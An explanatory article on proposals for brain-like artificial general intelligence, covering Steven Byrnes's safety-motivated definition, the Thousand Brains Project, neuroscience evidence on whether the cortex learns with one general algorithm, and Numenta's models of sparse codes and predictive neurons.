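# Brain-like AGI: proposals to build general intelligence from neuroscience

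## What does "brain-like AGI" mean?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain, whatever hardware it runs on. This definition comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) how people could safely use such an algorithm if someone wrote one. Some groups want to build something like it, including the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that grew out of the Californian company Numenta, and a few companies and laboratories that are trying to compute with living neurons.

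AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including learning new fields and running long projects unaided. Byrnes's example of such a project is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue. In January 2026 he judged that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, fell far short of that. High marks on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, would not change his mind, since a model could answer every question and still need a person to assign tasks and keep the project on course. He doesn't know exactly where AGI begins and has never found it useful to draw the line. "General" here refers to the ability to work things out, which got people to the moon without any evolved instinct for going there. It doesn't mean being able to solve every problem,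 which no algorithm or person can do.

The most important part of the definition is "principles of learning and cognition". For Byrnes, a program could qualify whether its engineers learned those principles by studying brains or discovered them independently. "Brain-like" also doesn't imply a humanlike character. Programmers would choose what the system finds rewarding, and Byrnes thinks a wrong choice would leave it indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

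### A little anatomy

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. The spike usually releases a chemical there, which makes the next cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, and most neuroscientists think lasting changes in their strength are a large part of how the brain stores what it learns.

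The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, central to perception, planning and language. A cortical column is a small patch of cortex that spans its full depth. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, helps select among possible actions. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. It also plays a part in social behavior. Byrnes points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes.

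Dopamine is a chemical that neurons near the top of the brainstem release into the striatum and parts of the cortex. Its level tends to jump when something turns out better than expected and dip when it turns out worse. This pattern closely resembles a training signal that computer scientists use, which is one reason neuroscience and computer science keep borrowing from each other.

### A little machine learning

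An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output, a formula measures the error L, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes all those derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. Deep learning means doing this with many layers of units. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, train further with human feedback and reinforcement learning.

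In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a score, and changes to score higher. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. A model-based agent also learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, so it can test plans before acting. Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games, works this way. Byrnes notes that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero, because no move would score higher than another.

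Many such agents also have an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of this scheme that nobody has yet invented in software. In his 2022 post *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished*, he wrote that brain-like AGI would match no known algorithm but would closely resemble actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning in the features that matter for safety.

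This literature frequently discusses a weakness of ordinary networks called catastrophic forgetting. When a network is trained on one task and then only on a different one, its performance on the first often collapses, because the new training overwrites the weights that held the old skill. People do not forget how to ride a bicycle when they learn to swim. Developers usually work around the problem by mixing old and new examples during training and then freezing the weights before release. This approach rules out continual learning, which means lasting learning during use without losing what was learned before.

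### Near neighbours

Whole brain emulation would copy one particular brain, including its wiring and memories, into a computer. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, this requires recording the activity of neurons, reconstructing their wiring, and building a digital model from both. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) requires a "whole brain" to include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

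Emulating a human brain is still a very long way off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest wiring map so far by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It is the result of a decade-long partnership. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and the paper says that modelling it "remains out of reach". Computing power is only part of the obstacle. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations approaching human scale, with simplified biophysics. But a simulation of that size would still need a map of a person's synapses to be a copy of that person's brain.

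Claims about flies also need care. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. Eon's public code built on research that appeared in 2024, and the company had not yet released the new part, the connection to the body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. In September hobbyists used the new male fly map and posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos whose source he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the demo for Beat Saber, a rhythm game, conceded that his fly was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others.

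Brain-like AGI would copy the way a brain learns without copying the contents of any particular brain, so it wouldn't need the mapping. Byrnes considers this far easier than understanding the brain in full, and compares it to training an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain what any of the network's millions of trained weights is for. The comparison holds only to the extent that the important parts of the brain start out empty and learn their contents, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

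Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in hardware. Intel's Loihi, for instance, has circuits that exchange spikes and keep memory close to the computation, which can save a lot of energy. But the choice of chip is separate from the choice of algorithm, since a neuromorphic chip can run an ordinary image classifier and a brain-like algorithm could run on ordinary processors. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) take this view of their own system in *The Thousand Brains Project*. They see no need to simulate spikes and are willing to depart from biology wherever an engineering solution works better.

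That leaves the ordinary neural network. Its units are mathematical approximations of neurons firing, but neurons make up only about half the cells in a human brain, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads MURI to Build Smarter Artificial Intelligence*. The announcement describes a project that adds artificial versions of the other main cell type, star-shaped astrocytes, to a network. The Thousand Brains software leaves out both spikes and astrocytes, so missing cells can't be what disqualifies deep learning. Clay and colleagues stress a difference in how the systems learn. Most leading AI systems learn from a fixed dataset, while theirs learns by moving a sensor over things and recording what it senses at each location.

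The boundary is still fuzzy. Many existing programs plan, learn from reward, or build a model of their surroundings, and Byrnes accepts that some of his assumptions about brain-like AGI would also apply to some of them. But he says the parts of brain-like AGI, together with how they connect, make up an architecture that doesn't exist yet.

### What to copy

The proposals disagree about how much of the brain a builder needs.

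The Thousand Brains Project aims to reproduce how the cortex learns. Clay and colleagues build their system from a repeating "learning module", modelled on the cortical column, and want it eventually to solve any task the neocortex can solve. They leave tasks such as multiplying enormous numbers to calculators and predicting protein structures to deep learning. The architecture has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system, which communicate through a common messaging protocol. None of these is a counterpart to the hypothalamus, so the system's goals are largely left to whoever deploys it.

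Byrnes thinks that view is incomplete. In his account, an intelligent agent needs both large learning systems, such as the cortex, and a reward function. The human reward function is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he holds that all human desires, including compassion, ultimately come from it. He regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for and isn't urging anyone to build it. He wants to work out what the reward function should contain before someone else has to write it.

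Other groups grow living neurons from stem cells, either in flat layers or as organoids (small three-dimensional tissues), and connect them to electrodes. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer of this kind. This approach is attractive because living neurons already have their own learning rules, so nobody has to understand those rules first. But a culture of cortical neurons lacks the brain's arrangement of parts; it has no hypothalamus, for example. Byrnes's definition covers principles, not materials, so a dish of human neurons would count as brain-like AGI only if it came to learn and plan as a brain does.

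### How the field got here

The oldest of these ideas comes from the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that the cortex repeats one basic unit, the column, and uses it for everything from touch to language. Jeff Hawkins, the architect of the PalmPilot handheld computer, published his own theory of the cortex in the 2004 book *On Intelligence* and founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, according to STVP's *Jeff Hawkins*, a Stanford profile. Cortical Labs started in 2019. Byrnes published his fifteen-post series on brain-like AGI safety in 2022 and announced a substantial revision in January 2026. Numenta released the Thousand Brains code in November 2024, when its chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, told Reuters that the technology was "still early". In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into a separate nonprofit, with Viviane Clay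 as director and seven full-time employees, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. Numenta continued to apply neuroscience to deep learning, while the Thousand Brains Project took on building a new form of AI. The project told its followers that independence would also protect the research from a corporate buyer who might shelve it.

In February 2026 George left Google DeepMind to lead AGI research at Astera, a Californian foundation. Its co-founder, McCaleb (2026), promised over $1 billion in resources over the next decade in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. McCaleb argues that current systems can't learn continuously from experience as people do, and that they need massive datasets where a person needs a handful of examples. The questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* overlap with the work of both Hawkins and Byrnes. They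 include what the structure of the neocortex can teach about learning from little data, and how an agent works out which of its actions earned a reward. Byrnes has done his safety research as an Astera employee.

### Does intelligence need a body and a society?

Some critics think the idea is confused. They argue that intelligence requires a body, so a brain in a vat or on a chip would not have it. They add that people get things done by trial and error and by cooperating across a society, and that no abstract faculty in an individual brain explains what they achieve.

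Byrnes takes a middle position on whether an AGI needs a body. He expects it to need some ability to act, but thinks that calling up a particular book and opening it to a particular passage might be enough. He cites Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), the Irish author and poet, who had quadriplegia all his life. Nolan's case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on dexterity, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on having a body, because he could see and hear, got hungry, and grew up among people who looked after him.

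Byrnes replies, more convincingly, that engineers could add whatever turns out to matter. They could give the AGI a virtual body in a simulated world or a robot body in the real one, and if hormones prove essential, they could program virtual hormones. The Thousand Brains Project lends this some support, even though few groups insist more on learning through movement. Clay and colleagues require only a sensor that the system can move and whose position it can track. The sensor could use touch or echolocation, and the system doesn't need a biological body. The remaining objection is mostly practical, because a robot can gather experience only as fast as the physical world allows, and a system in a simulator can learn only the physics that somebody has programmed.

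Byrnes agrees that cooperation in society matters enormously, but argues that individual brains must contribute something too. Billions of humans developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch over thousands of years, which billions of rocks could not have done. In his view, billions of AGIs with the same abilities as humans could do it too. He adds that a group of AGIs exchanging ideas in language would itself be an AGI that takes more chips to run. He also asserts that billions of today's LLMs would fail because they can't invent language unless their training data already contains it, but nobody has run that experiment.

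The argument is partly true by definition. Byrnes defines brain-like algorithms as capable of every intelligent behaviour that humans and their societies show, so a population of them could found a civilisation. The definition doesn't show that anyone can write such an algorithm. A society also depends on more than ability. According to Byrnes, friendship and the sense of justice come from the reward function that evolution gave people, and an AGI's designers might leave those drives out. AGIs without them might still trade and share results when it benefited them, but this is a more limited kind of cooperation than the critics have in mind.

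## Does the cortex learn with one general-purpose algorithm?

The hope of writing a brain-like algorithm rests largely on two claims about the cortex. The first, cortical uniformity, is that every area runs much the same algorithm, whether it handles sight, movement or grammar. The second, learning from scratch, is that the cortex starts with no useful content and learns all of it within a lifetime. People often conflate the two claims, but either could be true without the other.

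Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) gives the stricter definition. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would, and improve only through learning. A network with random weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. Genes could still supply much of the system, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns.

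The cortex could learn from scratch without being uniform. Byrnes says that 50,000 patches running 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still count as learning from scratch. He can't see how a cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch, but software can work that way. An engineer can load different trained weights into two copies of the same program, and one will recognise faces and the other will steer a car as soon as they start running. If genes did something similar, every area of the cortex would run the same algorithm and begin life already able to do its own task.

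Plasticity, the brain's capacity for lasting change, proves neither claim. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. The circuit does little more than count wins. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, keeps maps of sights and sounds aligned so that an animal looks straight at the source of a flash or noise. It can correct itself when an animal wears prism glasses, and Byrnes guesses that the mechanism might have about eight adjustable numbers. A cortex full of ready-made circuits, each with a few adjustable numbers, would also be plastic.

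### From the cortex to a computer

The argument from these claims to AGI goes roughly like this:

1. The human cortex produces general intelligence.
2. It does so with one learning method, repeated everywhere.
3. The instructions for that method fit in the genome, so they are fairly simple.
4. People can therefore discover the method.
5. A computer can run it.

The claim that the cortex produces general intelligence is roughly right but incomplete. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, wrote that much of human intelligence seems to come from an elaboration of the neocortex, whose basic layout was in place about 100 million years ago. He knew of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. But the cortex works in constant exchange with the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain, and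 with the striatum, and in Byrnes's account it also needs a reward function from outside, so copying only the cortex would leave out part of the system. The cerebellum seems more dispensable, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without one.

If the cortex learns by following rules for changing the strengths of connections between neurons, a computer can follow the same rules, though perhaps slowly. Most of the disagreement is about whether the cortex is uniform and whether its learning method is simple enough to find.

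### How alike are the areas?

Mountcastle's proposal came from anatomy and from recordings of single cells. In the 1950s he recorded from the touch area of the cat's cortex and found that cells stacked above one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus. By 1978 he was making a claim about the whole neocortex, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, an area's job depends mainly on its connections. Hubel and Wiesel (1979), in *Brain mechanisms of vision*, also called the cortex "morphologically rather uniform", with about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface.

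Mountcastle wrote of similar processing, and Information Philosopher notes that the word "algorithm" was Hawkins's. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allowed that modules may differ in their cells, connections and mode of processing from one large division of the brain to another. He expected a basic similarity only within a division, which is a weaker claim than that the whole cortex runs a single algorithm.

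Areas of the cortex do differ in structure. The hippocampus, which Byrnes counts as cortex in the broad sense, has about three layers, while most of the neocortex has six and the visual cortex of primates has more than six. The motor cortex has few of the small input cells that fill the fourth layer of sensory areas. Surveys of gene activity show the same broad classes of neuron across the human neocortex, but in different proportions, and the primary visual cortex stands out from the rest. Buxhoeveden thinks the variation in cell types and local wiring may rule out any rigid definition of the minicolumn, the narrow vertical chain of cells that many accounts treat as the smallest unit. Some anatomists go further, saying that the column has failed as a unifying idea and that researchers will therefore have to describe each area separately.

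Byrnes treats most of these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, whereas no useful program lies halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. The gradual change in anatomy is suggestive, but it needn't mean a gradual change in what the cells compute. Hawkins, in a remark that Byrnes quotes, says he thinks the areas have a huge amount in common, though he doesn't claim they are identical. Nobody has a good way to measure how much they share. For someone trying to build AGI, the practical test is whether fully understanding one area would give a researcher most of what they need to understand the others. Byrnes feels strongly that it would, but nobody yet understands any area well enough to check.

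More recent evidence comes from counts of cell types. In Asterisk magazine, the researcher Adam Marblestone cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He takes this as a sign that evolution put specialized machinery in those regions and left the cortex comparatively generic. The finding fits that explanation, but it doesn't show how much cortical areas differ from one another, because it compares the cortex with other parts of the brain. The number of cell types is also only a rough guide to the number of algorithms, since engineers build many different computer chips from a few kinds of transistor.

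### The rewired ferrets

Changing an area's input is a more direct test. The best-known experiments of this kind come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In newborn ferrets, researchers cut the pathway that carries signals from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus, and destroyed some of the areas where fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of the eye fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

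The auditory cortex normally holds a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a two-dimensional map of the retina in the rewired cortex instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired cortex also had clusters of cells that respond best to lines at a particular angle, as normal visual cortex does. The cells' tuning was comparable to that in visual cortex, though the overall map was less orderly.

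That left open how the animals interpreted the signals. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one hemisphere of each ferret's brain. According to the Mind Hacks blog post *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the experimenters trained each ferret to go left when a light reached the intact hemisphere and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, and the ferrets went left. This shows that the ferrets classed the signal with lights even though it arrived through auditory cortex. The post also concludes that they experienced the light as something seen, but a choice of direction can't establish that.

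Other studies support the same conclusion. Izraeli (2002) ran the converse experiment in hamsters whose eyes had been removed early in life, and found that sound activated visual areas of the brain. In people, scans from the 1990s showed activity in the primary visual cortex of blind volunteers as they read Braille. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head made early-blind readers misread the dots, so this activity seems to have helped them read. Later scans of people born blind found that parts of their visual cortex also respond to spoken sentences.

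Input evidently does a lot to determine what a patch of cortex does. The ferret results support that more strongly than they support a single algorithm throughout the cortex, because hearing and sight are both senses and their cortical areas have similar layers. They don't show whether the areas used for planning work like the areas that detect edges. The findings on language in blind people extend beyond the senses, although long-range connections that sighted people also have may explain part of them. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, also found that rewiring left the projections from thalamus to cortex unchanged, although it altered the links between the two hemispheres.

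None of this shows that the cortex learns from scratch. The auditory cortex might have started with a few generally useful circuits and applied them to whatever input it received. A commenter on Byrnes's post raises a related difficulty: animals whose eyelids have been kept shut since before they could see already have cells tuned to lines at particular angles. Byrnes answers that learning can begin before the eyes open, because spontaneous waves of activity sweep across the developing retina and may serve as training data. He may well be right, but this makes his hypothesis harder to test, since he can attribute almost any early ability to learning in the womb unless an experiment blocks the spontaneous activity.

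### Foals, babies and evolved modules

Many animals are competent soon after birth. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning explains much less of it than AI researchers tend to think.

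Byrnes accepts the behaviour but attributes much of it to the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision and movement. Zador cites mice's defensive reaction to a dark shape expanding overhead, which resembles a diving hawk, as an innate response to something seen. Byrnes cites the same reaction as an example of a circuit that lies entirely within the brainstem. His *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) explains why the circuit would have to be there. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't fix in advance which of its neurons will come to represent an approaching bird, so evolution couldn't have wired those neurons to the escape response. A second, innate visual system avoids this problem. This neatly explains why mammals have two visual systems, but the explanation assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, so it is only modest evidence for that claim.

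A walking colt therefore counts against learning from scratch only if its cortex controls the walking. Byrnes quotes some evidence about human babies from a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph. They argue that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. They also say that studies of early childhood often attribute to the cortex what the brainstem did.

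The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, number, space and other people. Much of the evidence comes from timing how long babies look at things. Infants a few months old look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another, as if they had expected it to stop. But by Byrnes's estimate, a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Some findings about newborns have also proved less reliable than they first seemed. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

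Faces are a harder case for Byrnes. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing faces but preferred them at first sight. He also notes that people and other primates have a particular cortical area for faces, and that patients who lose it never fully recover the ability to process faces. Byrnes can attribute the early preference to a brainstem mechanism that draws attention to faces, and the area's consistent location to inherited wiring, which his definition allows. But his view is incompatible with a cortical area that can tell faces apart before it has had anything to learn from. An experiment that found such an area, and ruled out both the brainstem and learning before birth as explanations, would refute his view for that area.

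The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, defend a broader view called evolved modularity. They describe the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for a problem that human ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat. They argue that a learner with no such preparation would face too many possible conclusions and have too little time. Byrnes agrees about many of the instincts, and his own list of innate reactions includes fear of heights and fear of snakes. He disagrees with them about whether the cortex contains any of the machinery. This matters for AGI because, if it does, anyone copying the cortex would have to copy many special mechanisms instead of finding a single method.

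### What fits in a genome

At first sight the size of the genome favours learning from scratch. Zador does the sum. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). Each letter is one of four, which makes two bits, so the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ synapses each, or roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, and a full list would therefore need

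10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has ample room for its whole wiring diagram.

Zador thinks the genome contains wiring rules that give the brain useful circuits at birth, so the brain doesn't learn everything from scratch. A genome can't list the connections, but a short rule for making them can wire up a very large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

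Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea in software in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit in a network a binary label, like a molecular tag on a neuron. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, and used the small one to generate new weights for the large one. On handwritten digits, a genome 322 times smaller than the large network produced weights that scored 94% before any further training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the score was still 79%.

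A small genome is therefore compatible with a lot of innate ability. But a real genome would have to compress the brain's wiring several hundred times more than the experiment's genome compressed its network. The method also fits the genome directly to weights that another network has learned, whereas natural selection acts only on whether animals survive and breed.

The results bear on evolutionary pretraining, a rival to the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. It holds that the cortex does learn, but starts from weights that evolution has already made useful, much as engineers start a new network from an old one. Byrnes rejects this view. Zador holds a more limited version, because the genome can carry only a little information, and he expects this limit to favour general wiring rules over detailed knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues got mixed results. A genome fitted to digits slightly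 slowed learning to recognise pictures of clothing. In a deeper network, compressed versions of the first two layers, fitted to photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, helped with house numbers more than direct copies of those layers did. The last two layers did worse than random weights. If the cortex has any pretraining, it may consist of simple features like edge detectors.

Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have supplied even those. In several parts of the brain, huge numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells seem to mix nearby inputs at random. The cerebellum alone has 50 billion of them. Whatever receives a random mixture has to learn what it means, so no inherited starting point would help. This argument is persuasive for the cerebellum but much less so for the cortex because, as the commenter replies, neighbouring cells in the fourth layer tend to respond to similar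 things, and their connections to the layers above aren't random. Byrnes gives most weight to his continued success, over years of work, in explaining facts about the mind by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch. Outsiders will find this hard to weigh, since a flexible theory can keep producing explanations even if it is wrong.

### Could people find the method?

The genome's size is poor evidence that the cortex's learning method is simple. Three billion letters at two bits each make 750 megabytes, which would fill about 375,000 pages as plain text. Only part of that concerns the brain, but even a small fraction would make a very long program.

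Byrnes has a better reason to expect a simple algorithm, which is that an algorithm able to learn almost anything has to rely on very general facts, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things. People invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors encountered, and he can't imagine a collection of special-purpose tricks doing that. Some complexity would remain, since one map of the cortex distinguishes 180 areas. But engineers could copy such details from published research, and not all of them can be essential, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

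Still, simple ideas can take a long time to find. Darwin's theory fits in a paragraph, but naturalists didn't have it until 1858. Neuroscientists don't yet agree on how the cortex learns from its errors. Neurons can't run standard backpropagation, and researchers have proposed many substitutes. Byrnes himself thinks a solution could come within five years or take a hundred.

Whether the cortex starts completely empty may also matter less than it seems. Byrnes's commenter eventually granted that a program could learn from scratch and end up working much as a brain does, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. Engineers could make up some of that time with more data or by pretraining the system. Mechanisms that differ between cortical areas would be a bigger obstacle, because extra training helps only if the learning algorithm can learn to do what those mechanisms do.

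## How does the Thousand Brains theory say the cortex works?

The Thousand Brains theory is Jeff Hawkins's account of what the repeating circuit of the cortex does. He proposes that every cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining sensory input with the location on the object that the input comes from. A person perceives one cup because many columns, each with its own model, converge on the same object. Hawkins and his colleagues at Numenta developed the theory over more than a decade, and many of its mechanisms come from their earlier work on memory and prediction.

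### Memory that predicts

In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins started from the idea that the cortex is mainly a memory that makes predictions. It stores sequences of patterns and, when it receives part of a familiar one, recalls what came next. In one of his examples, somebody moves the knob on your front door a few centimetres while you are out. You would notice as soon as you reached for it, although you have probably never thought about where the knob is, so your brain must have been predicting what your hand would feel.

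Numenta called its models of this process hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) described an early version, a hierarchy of nodes that passed probabilities up and down. Each node learned which inputs tend to occur together and which tend to come one after another. Numenta later rebuilt HTM from simulated neurons, and this version depends on sparse codes.

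A sparse code is a pattern in which only a few cells out of many are active. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out why such patterns are hard to confuse. Take 2,048 cells, of which 40 are active at any moment. The number of possible patterns is

C(2048, 40) = 2048! / (40! × 2008!) ≈ 2.37 × 10⁸⁴

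The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Two random patterns will practically never be identical, but real neurons misfire, so what matters more is how often a random pattern comes close to a stored one. On average the two share only 40 × 40 / 2048 ≈ 0.8 active cells. If a detector accepts any pattern that shares at least θ cells with the stored one, the chance of a false match is

P = Σ C(40, b) × C(2008, 40 − b) / C(2048, 40), summed from b = θ to 40

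Here C(40, b) counts the ways to pick b cells from the stored pattern, and C(2008, 40 − b) counts the ways to pick the rest from the other cells. With θ = 20, half of the active cells can be wrong and the chance of a false match is still only about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. If a detector connects to only 20 of the 40 cells and any 10 of them are enough for a match, the chance of a false match is less than 1 in 10¹².

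A network can also represent several possibilities at once, because several patterns can be active together without much confusion. If a network of 1,024 cells superimposes 20 patterns, each with 20 active cells, a random new pattern has about a 1 in 5.5 billion chance of being mistaken for one of them. All these figures assume random patterns, though. Numenta's own models give similar patterns to neighbouring places on an object, so mix-ups between similar things must be much more common than the figures suggest.

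### Neurons that expect their input

Pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, are more complicated than the units in ordinary artificial networks, which add up all their inputs. A pyramidal neuron has thousands of synapses spread along its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Most of these synapses are too far from the cell body to have much effect individually, but when roughly 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses are active together, the branch produces a small spike of its own.

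*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) treats each stretch of dendrite as a detector for a sparse pattern of active cells. In its example, 2,000 out of 200,000 cells are active, and a stretch has synapses from ten of them. A different random pattern would activate all ten about once in 10²⁰ tries. A neuron with 6,000 synapses that uses 20 for each pattern can recognise around 300 patterns.

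A spike on a distant branch usually raises the voltage of the cell body without making the cell fire. Hawkins and Ahmad propose that this slight rise is a prediction. When the expected input arrives through the synapses near the cell body, the primed cells fire a little sooner than their neighbours and silence them. If no cell was primed, all the neighbours fire together, which signals that the input was unexpected.

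The network arranges its cells in mini-columns. All the cells in a mini-column respond to the same input, but each learns to predict it in a different context. After training on the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the letter B activates one set of cells when it follows A and a different set when it follows X. C then also activates different cells in each sequence, so the network predicts D after ABC and Y after XBC. If it receives only BC, it predicts both D and Y.

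Hawkins and Ahmad tested a network of 2,048 mini-columns with 32 cells each on a stream that mixed repeated sequences with random elements, which limited any predictor to 50% accuracy. The network reached that limit after about 2,500 elements, while a version with one cell per mini-column reached only about 33%. When they changed the sequences, accuracy dropped and then recovered, because the network never stopped learning. Switching off up to 40% of the cells made almost no difference. *A cortical model for learning complex temporal structure in sensory streams* (Ahmad, Cui and Hawkins, 2017) also reported accuracy on par with LSTMs, a standard type of network for sequences at the time, on real-world data.

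Other researchers have criticised HTM for what it leaves out. Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, wrote that HTM and its main rivals had not explained how the cortex learns sequences with delays in them, how columns coordinate on precise timescales, or how attention changes sensory input. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* objects that HTM runs in abstract time steps and that its learning rules only partly match known biology. Hawkins and Ahmad had already conceded that their model ignores the timing of sequences. The spiking-neuron paper rebuilt HTM's sequence memory in continuous time, and it still learned sequences that depend on context, which suggests that the basic idea doesn't depend on the simplifications.

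### A finger on a cup

A sequence memory works for a melody, which changes even if the listener stays still. But much of what an animal senses changes because the animal moves. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) ask the reader to imagine reaching into a black box and identifying a coffee cup with one finger. One touch isn't enough, but after several touches in different places you know what it is and can predict what your finger will feel wherever you move it next.

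A memory of past movements could supply some of these predictions, but not for a path the finger has never taken. Hawkins concluded that the brain must track the finger's location on the cup. The location has to be in the cup's reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the cup, so that the handle's coordinates stay the same when somebody turns or moves the cup.

Suppose the column that receives input from the fingertip has already learned a cup, a bowl and a drinking glass. When the finger touches a smooth rim, cells in layer 4, the column's input layer, respond. All three objects have a rim, so the cells in layer 3 that stand for the cup, the bowl and the glass become active together. Cells in layer 6 represent the places on these objects where the finger might be.

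Now the finger moves down and to the left. A copy of the movement command reaches the column, and the layer 6 cells shift each possible location by the same amount. The column then primes its layer 4 cells for the features stored with the new locations, which are a handle if the object is the cup and a smooth wall if it is the bowl or the glass. The finger touches a handle, which fits only the cup, so the cells for the other two objects stop firing. From then on, the activity in layer 3 stays the same, while the activity in layers 4 and 6 changes with every touch. The column learns a new object by strengthening the synapses between the cells for each feature and the cells for its location.

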